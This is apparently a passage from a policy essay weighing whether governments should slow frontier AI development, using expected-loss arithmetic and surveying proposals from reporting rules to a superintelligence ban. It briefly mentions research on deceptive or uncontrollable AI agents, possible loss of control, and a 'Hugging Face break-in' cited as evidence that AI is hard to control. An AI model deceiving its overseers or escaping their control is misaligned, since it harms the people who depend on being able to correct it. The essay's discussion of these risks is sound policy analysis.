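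Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's motives but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks thinks companies should restrain themselves if they are worried, whereas Karpf thinks governments should set the pace because the companies have a conflict of interest. Karpf's conclusion follows better, because a company with a conflict of interest is a poor choice to regulate itself.

### Why a modest probability can be enough

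A homeowner doesn't need to believe that the house will burn down to buy fire insurance. The usual way to make such decisions is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

expected loss prevented = reduction in probability × size of the loss

Suppose that governments could delay the most advanced AI by a year, that ten million people would die because new medicines would arrive a year late, and that a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of disaster by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. How hard that reduction would be to achieve depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

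| Risk of disaster without the delay | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | just over 1% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | impossible, even if it removed all of it |

A year's delay would be worthwhile at a 10 per cent risk of extinction even if it reduced that risk only slightly, but at 0.1 per cent it would cause more deaths than it could possibly prevent. Even if AI would otherwise prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, the delay would need to reduce the risk by only 0.75 percentage points. These figures leave out future generations, who would make the loss from extinction much larger. They also assume that a disaster would kill everyone, and the loss would be smaller if some people survived.

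The calculation depends on how much a policy reduces the danger, and a year's delay might not reduce it at all if researchers waste the time or a less careful company catches up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deceptive or uncontrollable agents. He thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the size of the reduction.

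A well-known objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion trillion people. If you think there is a one in a thousand trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is a billion lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Almost everyone agrees that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where. Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way if they multiply a tiny probability by all the people who might ever live.

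The usual reply is that experts who take the danger seriously put its probability at 5, 10 or 25 per cent, which isn't minute, and that the example above counted only people alive today. The 25 per cent is Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

The reply works for anyone who accepts those estimates, but they are guesses about something that has never happened. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is one in a million can reasonably say that the argument is a Pascal's mugging after all. But a figure that low needs very good evidence, and Williams knows of no argument strong enough to support it. The objection is also harder to answer for a person donating to a campaign than for a government, because even if the risk is 10 per cent, the chance that one donation makes a difference might be one in a billion.

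### What people propose to do

The main proposals differ greatly in cost and in how worried someone would have to be to support them. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect information, prepare for emergencies and develop ways to restrain automated research. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wants Congress to pass a speed limit, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban. The table lists these roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

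| Proposal | Main cost | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on their automated research | Staff time, and some risk to trade secrets | An explosion is possible |
| Governments prepare for emergencies | Public money, much of it useful anyway | AI could advance very fast |
| Governments develop the means to slow AI | Research and diplomacy | A slowdown may become necessary |
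| New models wait 60 to 90 days before they help with AI research | Slower progress | Machines may soon design their successors alone |
| A pause, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | Most of the benefits of better AI | The danger is large, and other countries will stop too |

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to tell governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how people supervise the systems and what has gone wrong. They also suggest that governments consider placing inspectors inside the companies, as the United States already does at nuclear power stations. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion very unlikely could still support the reporting, because it would help show whether they are right.

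Their preparations include emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, better defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards that keep officials from using AI unlawfully. Most of these would be worth having even if AI progressed at an ordinary pace. The work has to start early, because new laws and vaccine factories take years.

The employees' letter is more modest than its reputation suggests. Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace of automated AI research. As Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they want governments involved. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would lose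 customers and the dangerous systems would arrive anyway. If OpenAI stopped, Anthropic would gain by carrying on. OpenAI faces the same incentives, so both companies carry on even if each would prefer a joint stop.

This is also the best answer to Sacks, who told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Each company can slow down a little on its own, as Anthropic has done, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and need government support.

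Chan and colleagues' methods for restraining research would require more confidence. They include limits on how quickly AI may become more capable, and ways to stop particular projects in a data centre. A government could prepare both and use them only if the danger grew.

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then negotiate with countries such as China. In a November essay, he developed these proposals into principles for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

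The earlier example had ten three-month training rounds, or about 30 months in all. Waiting 14 days in each round would add at most five months, while waiting 90 days would add up to 30 months, doubling the total. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already said that Amodei was proposing to slow a car near a cliff from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop it. The 14-day wait appalled him, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects the 50 to 85. Another weakness of the rule is that it limits how often new models arrive but not how much better each one is, so a company could respond by making fewer and larger improvements.

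Evaluators may not see enough to enforce such rules. Mowshowitz welcomes the companies' promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, but says the companies haven't fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their secrets. He also doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to write misleading ones.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced systems until a new government department wrote safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what outside experts think GPT-4 needed in 2023. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such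 systems, and reckless violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

On the day he unveiled the bill, Sanders told reporters that he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The expected-loss argument shows that someone can support a ban without thinking disaster likely, but a permanent ban gives up the benefits even if researchers later learn to build such systems safely. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, avoids this problem by calling for a prohibition that could end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

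### The case against slowing down

President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He also called the warnings a hoax. Both claims can be true only if AI is powerful enough to decide a contest between great powers but easy for the winner to control. The Hugging Face break-in makes it harder to believe that AI would be easy to control.

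The worry about China is more serious than the talk of a hoax. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the world might get the same dangerous systems a little later from a government that answers to nobody. The Chinese government has rejected a slowdown, and the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei himself thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of this worry. He wants to keep advanced chips away from China so that American companies can go more slowly without losing their lead. That might work, but it also gives the Chinese government a reason to believe that he is trying to hold China back.

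The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says in Common Dreams that China is worried about the danger too, and that it is too early to give up on a treaty. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the treaty, and the employees' letter asks governments to develop such checks.

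Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, any long pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against waiting 60 days, particularly since clinical trials take years however quickly AI designs the drug.

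Finally, governments could misuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to have that power ready, warn that a badly written law could let officials hold back every company except a favoured one. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about making the officials who would control it trustworthy. Courts and published rules would reduce this danger but would also make it harder for a government to act quickly in an emergency.

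Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but passing a law over Trump's veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. An executive order already rules out compulsory licences for new models. Reporting requirements would probably face less resistance than a ban, since they wouldn't delay medicines or give China an advantage.
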